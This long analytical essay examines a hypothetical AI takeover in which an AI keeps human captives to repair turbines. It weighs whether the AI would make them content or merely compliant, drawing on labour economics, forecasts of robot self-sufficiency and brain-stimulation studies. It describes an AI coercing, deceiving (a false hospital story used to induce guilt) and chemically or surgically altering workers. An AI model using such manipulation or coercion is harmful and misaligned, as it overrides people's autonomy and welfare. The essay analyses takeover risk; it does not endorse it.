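Rewiring would avoid this if it could remove the wish to leave and nothing else. That would suit the optimiser best, but no one yet knows how to do it to an adult human brain. *Brave New World* illustrates the risk with a scientist who breeds workers who are full-grown at six and a half but too stupid even for Epsilon work. His process changes a person either completely or not at all. The worry A. Nobody raises about unpredictable side effects is strongest for an AI with a minimal population, which can't spare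 anyone. An AI with millions of captives and no concern for them could practise until the operation worked.

It is harder to say how much agency a rewired mechanic would keep. The forum user rgb quotes Lucius Caviola on the "happy servants" problem, which compares AI systems built to enjoy serving with genetically engineered human servants. Such people would be happy and might be very capable, but they would have no desire for autonomy. A mechanic like this could still use the judgement the optimiser needs, for example to reject a bad repair plan or even refuse an order that would damage the turbine. But she could not seriously consider refusing to serve, which would threaten the optimiser, because nothing she cared about would give her a reason to.

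Direct stimulation could produce the most intense pleasure, but someone who receives it constantly may lose any reason to work. The AI could instead stimulate the mechanic for a few seconds after each good repair. The stimulation would then be a wage, the *w* of the participation constraint, and each dose would use almost no resources. The mechanic would keep her old preferences but gain a very strong new one, and she might spend the hours between doses craving the next. She would work eagerly but would not necessarily be content.

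### Contentment or only compliance

Misery harms an optimiser only by reducing output, so the optimiser has a reason to remove whatever causes the loss, which may not be the misery itself. A mechanic will sabotage a turbine only if she wants to do harm, has some hope that it will achieve something, and has an opportunity. If the AI takes away the wish or the hope, she can be as unhappy as before and never touch the machine. A. Nobody observes that revolts start among people who believe an alternative is possible, who are not necessarily the most oppressed. If this is right, an AI could protect itself by hiding the alternatives, without making anyone happier.

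An optimiser might not need to alter people. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI and human life, Stock (2026) imagines an AI that persuades people to build its power stations and mine its rare earths. They believe that the idea is theirs and that the AI serves them. Stock doesn't hold doomsday views, and part of his point is that people already do this work enthusiastically. Deceived workers would comply without force or surgery, and they might be as happy or unhappy as workers are now. The deception would be harder to keep up in the power station case, where the mechanics know that they are captives.

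Illness and suicide are more closely connected with how people feel. An AI might remove a mechanic's impulse to kill herself without relieving the despair that caused it, but she would probably still sleep badly and lose concentration. On this argument, an AI that needs careful work has a good reason to relieve distress severe enough to damage her health or attention. It has much less reason to relieve loneliness that she can bear, or regret that troubles her only after her shift.

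The most productive mood might not be a happy one either. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), considers digital copies of human brains (emulations). An emulation's owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, so we couldn't infer how it felt from how hard it worked. It would feel whatever made it most productive in its job.

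Bostrom doesn't claim to know which state of mind would be best for most jobs. He thinks it could be joyful eagerness, or it could be a "sullen or anxious fixation" on finishing the task without mistakes. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at about 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderate happiness helps human minds to function. But what helped hunter-gatherers may not help altered workers in a very different world. People may also have evolved to be cheerful partly because it makes them look healthy and popular, and an owner who doesn't need workers to look that way might make them less cheerful.

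His uncertainty applies only partly to the mechanics. An owner could presumably replace a ruined emulation with a saved copy, whereas an AI that ruins a mechanic has to train another, so the AI has more reason to avoid making its workers miserable. Fenoaltea's argument that fear harms careful work is also a reason not to keep them anxious. It applies less to a flat, joyless concentration, which involves no fear and may suit inspecting bearings well.

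The case for contentment also weakens as the AI's control improves. Better cameras make sabotage easier to catch and spare turbines make it less damaging, so the AI would gain less by removing the motive for sabotage. Contentment would remain valuable mainly where the AI cannot watch or check the work, as with emergency caretakers.

Making people feel better might even make them harder to control. *Totalitarian*, an essay critical of Huxley's novel, notes that low social status goes with poor functioning of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain that affects mood. The essay argues that improving serotonin function would probably make a person less likely to submit to authority, and calls Huxley's happy conformists implausible. The evidence is thin, since the essay admits that properly controlled human studies are lacking, and low status might cause the poor function. The possibility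 still matters, because an optimiser would choose a drug that left a mechanic sad and obedient over one that made her cheerful and defiant.

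## How long people would be needed, and when changing them pays

An optimiser has to choose between miserable mechanics and contented ones only while it still needs mechanics. Some writers expect that period to be so short that the choice would hardly arise, while others expect it to last for decades. The length matters because the optimiser would use most of the resources needed to alter a person at the start, and could recover them only over the time that she goes on working.

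### Better tools than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would replace people early in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. People have symmetrical bodies and their factories make symmetrical wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently. They make the same argument against the hope that an AI would keep humans for their art or for the truths they discover.

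Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the AI does need humans. They argue that it still wouldn't want the humans who are alive today, because it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer "improved" people. It would probably keep these people in farms, using as few resources on them as egg producers use on hens. The farms would not last either. Companies are already trying to make beef without cattle, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be far fewer cows if our technology were better. In their view, only an AI that cared about people at least a little would keep them alive and well.

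The argument is in one respect stronger for the power station, where the AI values only the repairs, not the mechanic herself. But it compares people with the best tool that could exist, while an AI has to work with the best tool it has. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves remark that humanity still has no more efficient way to make eggs than hens. We can't tell from their reasoning how many years an AI would have no more efficient way to get repairs than human mechanics.

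The reasoning does suggest that the AI might redesign people in the meantime to need fewer resources and produce more. A redesigned mechanic might eat less and have steadier hands, and she could be either happy or wretched. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says there is no real chance that such an AI would keep people "healthy and happy and free", but that doesn't rule out people being healthy and happy in captivity. Breeding better mechanics would take nearly twenty years per generation, so an AI that expected to replace people soon would have no reason to start.

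### Directing people before replacing them

An AI could be able to seize a country and still be unable to build a robot that changes a bearing. The usual explanation is that machines will learn to do most thinking before most physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, gives several reasons for this. Offices produce plenty of data on how people do cognitive tasks, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Once a company has trained a capable AI, it can also run millions of copies at once, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had invented a perfect one.

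Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a stage of AI-directed human labour before robots take over. An AI would watch and listen to workers through phones they wore, advise them from moment to moment and coordinate them on large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Roughly a factor of two would come from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, three from running organisations better, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. They present these numbers as guesses.

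None of the estimated gain depends on changing what anyone likes or wants, so an AI that had just taken over the power station could get a large improvement from earpieces alone. It would probably use those before it tried brain surgery. Robots would then take over one task after another, leaving people with the jobs that robots still did worst.

### Years or decades

In a January 2026 post for her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes a milestone that would mark the end of this dependence. She calls it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with all the mines, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She also finds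 it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks, as in the power station.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her forecast in their published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* His median estimate is that AI will become self-sufficient in 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that this happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

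Cotra and Lee differ mainly over what is wrong with present robots. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies, so better AI would make them useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious obstacle too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. He thinks a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth having. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will profit from training AI systems on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

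Lee and Cotra come closer to agreement about the stage before self-sufficiency. Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, and he thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people, or at least some number in the thousands, might be enough, but Lee expects the AI to need far more, perhaps tens of millions. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the machines cannot.

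Even good robots would take time to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories could at first double the number of robots about once a year. They also estimate that people had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. Ten doublings would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 million, enough to replace the tens of millions of people in Lee's estimate. This would take ten years at a steady pace. It would take a little over five if the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots had doubled three times, which Davidson and Hadshar would expect if robots improved as fast as the economy as a whole has.

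In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects a faster change once AI can do all human cognitive work. He thinks hardware is not the main difficulty, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the late 1940s. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But even he expects robot production to take a few years to reach tens of millions of units, because there are too few machine tools to build the factories faster. He says more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

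His six-week figure assumes a free worker's wage, and a captive could be much cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that two captives on twelve-hour shifts do the work of one robot, and that feeding, housing and guarding them costs $20 a day in total. The $30,000 robot would then take about four years to pay for itself, even if it used no electricity and never broke down. An AI might therefore keep captives for some time after it could replace them. Their lower cost would matter less as robots became cheaper, or if the robot also did better work.

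Under these forecasts, an AI could depend on people for anything from a few years to several decades. The forecasts don't cover when an AI might take control. If it did so this year, it would need a great many people, but it might need none if it waited until robots were everywhere. In another post, Cotra describes a late stage at which people would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. An AI would face the choice between making people content and leaving them suffering if it took control well before then.

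### The people AI agents already hire

There is some evidence from 2026 about AI systems that need people for physical tasks. In February, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies ran low.

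The real demand seems to have been much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing they could retrieve on 20 February and found 303. A single listing could ask for hundreds of workers, and the site's figure of about 12,000 matched the total number of workers the 303 listings asked for. So the 11,000 advertisements were probably places for workers too. Only 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, and a person could have been using those channels. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these showed no assigned worker.

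YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked again on 31 May and found 779 listings that asked someone to do a task. Almost half involved acting in the physical world. The site labelled only 72 requesters' listings as coming from an agent or bot, and those requesters used only 20 different names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings. Of two rival markets, one had a single listing and the other had none.

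In a clearer case of an AI managing people, the company Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also muddled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

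These cases support the claim that AI systems can need people for physical work, though today's agents still manage people clumsily and seem to hire few of them. The agents got help by offering money. An AI at the start of a takeover might do the same, because many people will dig a trench for a wage without asking who wants it. Its workers could still leave, which would give it a reason to treat them tolerably. They would lose that protection if the AI also came to control every other employer.

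### Guilt and inspiration

*Motivational investments and financial incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2025) models how an employer's treatment of workers depends on their freedom to leave when the employer can also change how they feel about the work. A motivational investment is spending by an employer to change how a worker feels about effort, rather than to pay or punish her. The economics of coercion holds preferences fixed, and this model fills part of that gap.

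As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer sees whether the worker succeeds but not how hard she tried. Her effort *e*, between 0 and 1, is also her chance of success. He pays her a bonus *b* if she succeeds and nothing if she fails, and he can't fine her. Before she starts, he can add an amount *ψ* to her motivation, with each extra unit costing him more than the last.

He can invest in what Ghatak and Wahhaj call guilt. Society has some idea of how hard a person in this job ought to work, *e*<sub>c</sub>, and the investment makes it more painful for her to fall short of it. Her payoff is

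*be* − *e*²/2 − *ψ*(*e*<sub>c</sub> − *e*)²/2.

The first term is her expected bonus, the next is the burden of her effort, and the last is her guilt. More guilt makes her work harder but leaves her worse off for any given bonus.

Alternatively he can invest in inspiration, for instance by hiring a mentor who makes the work feel lighter. Her payoff is then

*be* − *e*²/(2*ψ*),

so a larger *ψ* shrinks the burden of effort. She works harder and is also better off.

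Ghatak and Wahhaj ask whether an employer who invests more in a worker's motivation will pay her a higher or a lower bonus. When motivation becomes cheaper, the two are complements if he raises both, and substitutes if he invests more but lowers the bonus. Which they are depends on whether the participation constraint binds, meaning that the worker's outside option is good enough to force the employer to offer better terms than he otherwise would.

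| | Guilt and bonus | Inspiration and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Participation constraint binds | Complements | Substitutes |
| Participation constraint does not bind | Substitutes | Independent |

The top row describes a worker who could easily leave. Guilt makes her job worse, so the employer has to pay her more to keep her, while inspiration makes it better, so he can pay her less. The bottom row describes a worker who would stay anyway, so the employer can use guilt in place of pay. Inspiration doesn't change the best bonus for him to offer, because each unit of bonus produces more effort but he also has to pay the bonus more often.

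When the constraint binds, a better outside option leads the employer to invest less in guilt and more in inspiration, and to pay a higher bonus in both cases. Ghatak and Wahhaj suggest that Amazon's warehouses fit the result for guilt. The company uses handheld scanners to track how long workers spend off task, and managers warn or dismiss those who can't explain the gaps. In a survey of its warehouse workers across the US, 41% felt pressure to work faster most or all of the time. Early in the pandemic, when other jobs were scarce, Amazon hired 175,000 people in two months and was increasingly criticised for its surveillance. In late 2021, when it was struggling to find staff, workers told a reporter that it had eased off on reprimands. But as Ghatak and Wahhaj acknowledge, the threat of dismissal does more than make workers feel guilty, so the case doesn't test the model cleanly.

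They also use survey data on the management of about 6,200 firms. They expected firms with better-educated staff, who presumably have better alternatives, to monitor performance less and reward it more when unemployment was low. The estimates mostly fit this pattern, but their statistical significance depends on the cutoff for low unemployment. Only one of the five results is even marginally significant with a looser cutoff, while four are clearly significant with a stricter one. The data also describe free employees, so the results may not apply to captives.

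Ghatak and Wahhaj describe themselves as "agnostic" about which kind of motivation an employer would choose, because that depends on which methods are available and what they cost.

### A worked example

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what would follow for a captive. Suppose a successful repair is worth 1 to the AI, and an effort of *e* lowers the mechanic's utility by *e*²/2. The bonus is anything she values, such as better food or an hour outdoors.

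If the AI doesn't alter her, she raises her effort until it equals the bonus, so *e* = *b*. The AI's profit is her chance of success times what it keeps from each success, *b*(1 − *b*), which is largest when *b* = 0.5. The profit is then 0.25, and her welfare is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

Now suppose the AI makes her feel guilt of 0.2 for each unit by which her effort falls short of 1. (In the original model guilt grows with the square of the shortfall, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic easy.) She now works 0.2 harder at any bonus, so *e* = *b* + 0.2, and the AI does best by cutting the bonus to 0.4. Her effort rises to 0.6 and the AI's profit to 0.36. Her expected bonus is 0.24, and subtracting 0.18 for effort and 0.08 for guilt leaves her at −0.02.

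Suppose instead that the AI inspires her, which divides the burden of any given effort by 1.44. She then chooses *e* = 1.44*b*. The best bonus is still 0.5, her effort is 0.72 and the profit is again 0.36. Her welfare rises to 0.36 − 0.18, or 0.18.

| | Bonus | Effort | Profit before the cost of the change | Mechanic's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
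| Guilt | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Inspiration | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Either change brings the AI an extra 0.11. It is indifferent to whether the mechanic ends up at −0.02 or 0.18, so it will choose whichever change uses fewer resources. If guilt uses 0.30 and inspiration uses 0.31, the AI will make her feel guilty.

The comparison assumes that she cannot do better by refusing. Suppose instead that she has a fairly poor alternative, worth 0.1 to her. She would still accept the job if she were unaltered or inspired, but if the AI made her feel guilty, it would have to raise her bonus to about 0.57 to compensate. Its profit from guilt would then fall to about 0.33, and inspiration would be more profitable if the two changes cost the same. The original comparison would still apply to a captive, who has no such alternative.

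With an outside option of 0.25, the constraint binds in all three cases, and the example reproduces the top row of Ghatak and Wahhaj's table. The AI must pay a bonus of about 0.71 to an unaltered mechanic, 0.75 to a guilty one and 0.59 to an inspired one.

Much stronger alterations would make the difference starker. If the guilt were 1 for each unit of shortfall, the mechanic would work at full effort for no bonus. She would feel no guilt, because she would never fall short, but the effort would reduce her welfare to −0.5. If inspiration removed almost all the burden of effort, she would also work at full effort for almost no bonus, but her welfare would be slightly above zero. The AI would gain nearly the same amount from either alteration. Inspiration therefore protects her from the worst result, but it doesn't give her a particularly good life if her owner can make work effortless.

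### How long a change takes to pay for itself

The profits above leave out the cost of changing her. The change is worth making if the gain per period, multiplied by the number of periods she goes on working, exceeds that cost. If the change costs 0.5 and gains 0.11 per period, the AI needs about 4.5 periods to recover the cost. It will therefore change her if it expects to keep her for twenty periods, but if it expects to replace her after three, it will leave her as she is, whether or not she is miserable.

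An AI might not know when a worker's replacement will arrive. Suppose each period has the same chance of ending with a robot ready to take over from her. Changing her is worthwhile only if that chance is below 22%. At 10%, she can expect to work for ten periods, which is long enough to justify the change, but at 25% she can expect to work for only four, which is too short.

The number of captive workers also matters, because the AI has to develop a method before using it. Suppose that development takes 6,000 units of resources and each operation takes another 0.5. Over ten periods each altered worker brings in 1.1 units, which leaves 0.6 after subtracting the operation, so the AI needs more than 10,000 workers to come out ahead. It would make a net loss with the thousand people Cotra asks about, but with the tens of millions Lee expects, it would recover the resources spent on development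 more than a thousand times over. If the workers stay for only three periods, the AI loses on every operation, so it can't come out ahead with any number of workers.

Fast growth would give an AI even more reason to prefer quick returns. If, as Binder estimates, a fully automated economy could double its output every year, resources spent on machines would be worth twice as much a year later. Altering a mechanic would then be a better use of those resources only if it returned as much as it used within about a year, even if the mechanic worked forever. Alterations would meet this requirement more easily early on if a shortage of skilled people limited the building of machines, because each repair would then be worth much more to the AI.

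If the AI needs people only briefly, it therefore has more reason to leave them as they are, or to change them in ways that need little initial investment. That rules out changing them through upbringing and probably through rewiring, but not through a drug, which the AI can stop buying when the mechanic's replacement arrives.

Making people feel guilty may take even less effort. The AI could tell the mechanic, truthfully or not, that a hospital will lose its electricity if her turbine fails. That takes no surgery and uses a conscience she already has. The AI could also try to inspire her with a speech, but she has good reason to distrust speeches from her captor, whereas she might worry about the patients even if she only half believed they existed. If so, an AI that needs people only briefly is more likely to use guilt than inspiration. But this depends on psychology that the model leaves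 out, and a persuasive AI might find inspiration just as easy.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the employer can't punish failure. Suppose the AI can punish it, and can also make refusal worse for the mechanic than −0.5. It could threaten her with a punishment of 1 for failing and pay her nothing. She would put in full effort, which in this example means she always succeeds, so the AI would never carry out the threat. It would make a profit of 1, and no alteration could improve on that. In real work even a careful mechanic sometimes fails, and Fenoaltea's evidence that fear spoils careful work suggests that threats would work less well than this. But where threats are effective, an AI has less to gain from changing what people want.

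The payback rule also assumes that the AI knows what a change will require and what it will do. If one operation in ten left a mechanic unable to work, the average gain would fall from 0.11 to 0.074 a period, and the AI would need almost seven periods to recover its 0.5. If three in ten went wrong, the gain would almost disappear. The AI could improve with practice, but unless it had plenty of mechanics to spare, it would be practising on ones it needed.

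Finally, the model contains a single worker, whose welfare matters to her employer only when it affects whether she takes the job. Real workers can talk to each other, so mechanics who found out that the hospital story was false would tell the others, and the AI would lose its influence over all of them at once. Unhappy workers can also cause damage. If the mechanic at −0.02 caused even slightly more damage on average than the mechanic at 0.18, an AI that needed the same resources for either change would no longer be indifferent between them, and would choose inspiration.

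That preference would be for a mechanic who finds effort easier, not necessarily one who is content with her life. Inspiration leaves her wanting the bonus as much as before. A drug that made her content with whatever she had might also stop her wanting better food or an hour outdoors, and the AI would then have to find her another reason to repair the turbine.

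## Whether contented people keep working

Whether a contented mechanic keeps repairing the turbine depends on how her contentment is tied to what she does. The optimiser could give her free pleasure, which stays at full strength whether or not she works. It could give her earned pleasure, which she gets only after doing something useful. Or it could raise her baseline, so that her mood still rises and falls with events but never drops to misery.

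The philosopher David Pearce has long argued for a raised baseline of mood, to end suffering in all sentient life rather than to run a workforce. In a talk abstract reproduced on HedWeb, he calls this "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". A creature would keep functioning, but its feelings would never fall below "hedonic zero", the point at which a feeling is neither good nor bad. Its mood would still have to change in response to events. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *David Pearce*, he contrasts his gradients with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss". Such bliss would not depend on events, so someone in that state would feel the same whether a turbine was running smoothly or on fire.

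The simplified model of the mechanic's bonus, in which she works until her effort *e* equals the bonus *b*, shows why the difference matters for output. Suppose the AI adds a fixed amount of pleasure *P*, which she gets whatever she does. Her payoff becomes

*P* + *be* − *e*²/2.

Since *P* doesn't depend on her effort, raising her baseline leaves her working as hard as before, and the AI gets the same output, provided she still cares as much about the bonus. She probably won't if the free pleasure is at full strength, because an hour outdoors can add little to a feeling that is already as good as it can be. If the bonus is worth a fraction *k* of what it used to be, her effort falls to *kb*, and if *k* is zero she does nothing.

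Earned pleasure acts as a wage that uses almost no resources. If the mechanic values the burst of stimulation after each successful repair at 1, she works at full effort for no other pay, and the AI's profit rises from 0.25 to nearly 1. Earned pleasure is then by far the best choice for the AI, but this result depends on assumptions about brains. Relevant experiments began in the 1950s, when researchers found that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward.

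### Rats at the pedal

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats will work for an electric current in certain parts of the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the experiments that followed. A rat sat in a box with a pedal, and each press sent a current through wires in its brain for at most half a second. It got no other reward. With the current off, a rat that had finished exploring the box pressed the pedal at most about five times an hour. With the current on and the wires at the back of the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and other drives, it often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, fell asleep, and carried on at the same rate when it woke.

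In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) made hungry rats choose between food and brain stimulation. The rats could get food only during a short period each day, when they could also press a bar for stimulation. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so persistently that they starved.

Such rats worked extraordinarily hard for their pleasure and would also suffer for it, although writers often use them as a warning about free pleasure. In another experiment Olds describes, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks to their feet for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

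The rats are therefore better evidence about a mechanic who controls the switch than about one who lies in unbroken bliss. A mechanic with the switch would be busy pressing it, and would neglect the turbine for the same reason that the rats neglected their food. An AI that used stimulation would have to keep the controls out of her reach, which might be difficult because her job is to take machines apart.

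Two other results suggest that an AI could get useful work out of the same desire. Olds reports that rats learned a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, but only 12 by the fourth. They received no stimulation before the first run each day, so the memory of the reward was enough to make them run. A mechanic might likewise come to work without first getting a dose. Whether the desire faded depended on where the wires were. One rat with wires in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the pedal 1,000 times whether it had an hour or a whole day. Rats with wires in the hypothalamus showed no such satisfaction. An AI that needed people to work long shifts would choose a site where stimulation never left them satisfied.

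### Steering by reward

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) describe an experiment that came closer to earned pleasure. They fitted five rats with small radio backpacks and put wires into the brain areas that receive signals from the left and right whiskers. They put another wire into the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in the brain's reward system. An operator with a laptop made a rat feel a touch on one side, and stimulated the reward site if the rat turned that way.

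Talwar told Science News' *Rescue Rat* that the rats needed only 5 or 10 minutes to learn that moving forward brought rewards. After a week of training they turned on cue without a reward, according to Innovations Report's *Remote-Controlled Rats*, although frequent pulses still drove them through new places. Operators up to 500 metres away steered them up ladders and through pipes. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* describes operators also steering them over collapsed concrete and into bright open spaces that rats normally avoid. John Chapin, who led the team, told the journalist Steve Connor that a rat could search for an hour without seeming tired or bored.

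Unlike in the earlier cases, the animal here does useful work for stimulation. The work is divided as in the earpiece example. The operator decides where to go, and the rat finds its own footing on the rubble, which robots of the time did badly. An AI that understands the turbine but lacks only hands could use a mechanic in much the same way.

The method also had limits. Even continuous stimulation couldn't make a rat jump from a dangerous height. Talwar thought the rats weighed the difficulty of an obstacle against the pleasure of getting past it. This limit might be useful to an AI that relies on human workers, since a mechanic who would climb into a spinning turbine for a reward would soon be hurt or killed. A bigger problem was that the operator had to see what the rat was doing. Robin Murphy, who builds rescue robots, asked Science News how anyone would guide a rat that was out of sight,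 and whether the rewards would keep it on task among distractions.

Whenever the AI couldn't judge a repair, it would face the same difficulty as the trainer who can't see the hungry dog. A mechanic who badly wants the next burst has a motive to cheat, for instance by not reporting a crack. Rats will starve for this reward, so it is a far greater temptation than a better dinner, and its strength is a disadvantage in careful work that nobody can check.

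### Wanting and liking

Talwar said that his rats felt "nirvana", but he inferred this from how eagerly they worked, and he may have been wrong. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, which is the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on behaviour, from liking, which is the pleasure of having the reward. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly separate brain systems. Wanting relies heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger, while liking seems to depend on small areas that respond to the brain's own opioids and related chemicals.

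Berridge and Robinson measured liking by facial expressions instead of by how hard an animal worked, since rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they describe rats whose dopamine they had almost entirely destroyed with a toxin. The rats still liked sugar, licking their lips as usual when it reached their tongues, but they no longer did anything to get it. They would not eat and would have starved without tube feeding.

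Electrical stimulation can do the reverse. In *What psychological process mediates feeding evoked by electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus?* (1991), Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used a current that made rats eat eagerly. The rats didn't lick their lips more at the taste of sugar, as they should have if the current had worked by making food more pleasant, and they showed more signs of dislike. Facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but they are separate from how much the rats ate.

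*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a human case that points the same way. Doctors had put an electrode into the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, of a woman with chronic pain, and she found that the current also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back. She got some pleasure from it, so this isn't wanting without any liking. But the pleasure hardly seems great enough to explain the behaviour, and someone simply enjoying herself would not ask her family to stop her.

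An optimiser that seeks output needs people to want to work. Their liking it matters only if liking produces wanting, and the experiments suggest that the optimiser could raise one without the other. In the model, a mechanic who acts as though each repair were worth 1 to her works at full effort, at a burden of 0.5. If the stimulation is as pleasant as her eagerness suggests, her welfare is 0.5. If it gives her no pleasure, her welfare is −0.5, the same as under the strongest guilt. The AI's profit is the same in both cases, and she looks equally keen from outside. Earned pleasure may therefore be earned relief from craving, which it would be a mistake to call contentment.

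However, the rats without dopamine suggest that someone could feel pleasure and still lack the motivation to work. If a drug made a mechanic enjoy everything but damaged her wanting, she would enjoy her food, but somebody would have to feed her. An AI that aimed only at good feelings could cause this by accident.

### A woman who feels almost no pain or fear

A raised baseline avoids both extremes, if a person can live with one. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known candidate, a woman from Scotland. At 66 she needed only paracetamol after a thumb operation that is normally very painful. She carries a common variant of the FAAH gene and lacks a piece of DNA near it, in a stretch the researchers named FAAH-OUT. FAAH normally breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts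 on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four people used for comparison.

She had the lowest possible score on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic, and she said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The Wikipedia article *Jo Cameron* describes her as a retired teacher, so she had also held down a job. Unlike the rats at the pedal, she had an ordinary life with children and work, so very low levels of fear and pain don't by themselves make someone unable to work.

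The woman Habib and colleagues describe had some problems that would worry an employer of mechanics. She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. She forgot words in the middle of sentences and mislaid her keys. Her right thumb joint had become deformed, making the thumb harder to use, and her hip had degenerated severely, but neither joint hurt. A mechanic like her would be calm in an emergency, but she might also wear out her hands without complaining.

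People who cannot feel pain at all fare much worse. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan. Each had inherited two broken copies of a gene that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. They could feel touch, warmth and pressure, and their parents, teachers and doctors thought they had normal intelligence. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly when they were small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that adults noticed only when the child limped or stopped using a limb. The boy who first drew the researchers' attention used to put knives through his arms in street performances. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

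*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a report on three Bedouin sisters with changes in the same gene, describes similar burns and fractures, along with lost toes. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) finds that people with the condition generally die younger. Most of the cases it reviews involve a different mutation, which also stops people sweating and sometimes impairs their intelligence, so lack of pain is not the only cause of their earlier deaths.

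The Scottish woman may have avoided the worst injuries because she still feels some pain. She once rated her pain at 1 out of 10 after her hip replacement, and tests found that her sensitivity to painful heat was reduced but not absent. This would fit Pearce's view that a creature needs signals that vary with damage, but doesn't need them to be agonising. But she is one person, and her case doesn't show how weak the signals can be before injuries mount up.

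In an interview with Ludwig Raal, Pearce proposes replacing pain altogether with "a more civilized signaling system". The surgeon Paul Brand tried something similar. According to the International Leprosy Association, Brand had found that people with leprosy lose fingers and toes because the disease destroys the nerves that would warn them of injury. *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), which he wrote with Philip Yancey, describes how his team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light. Patients ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish what they were doing. An electric shock worked better, but patients switched off the device before doing anything that might trigger it.

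Unlike his patients, a captive would not be free to ignore the alarm. An AI could also watch a mechanic's hands through a camera and tell her to stop, or cut off her reward if she didn't. This would catch a burn more readily than a strained tendon. The failure is still awkward for Pearce, because it suggests that a warning has to matter to the person who gets it, and pain matters mainly because it is unpleasant. He could answer that a sharp fall from great happiness to mild happiness would matter too, but this is untested because nobody has been engineered to feel that way.

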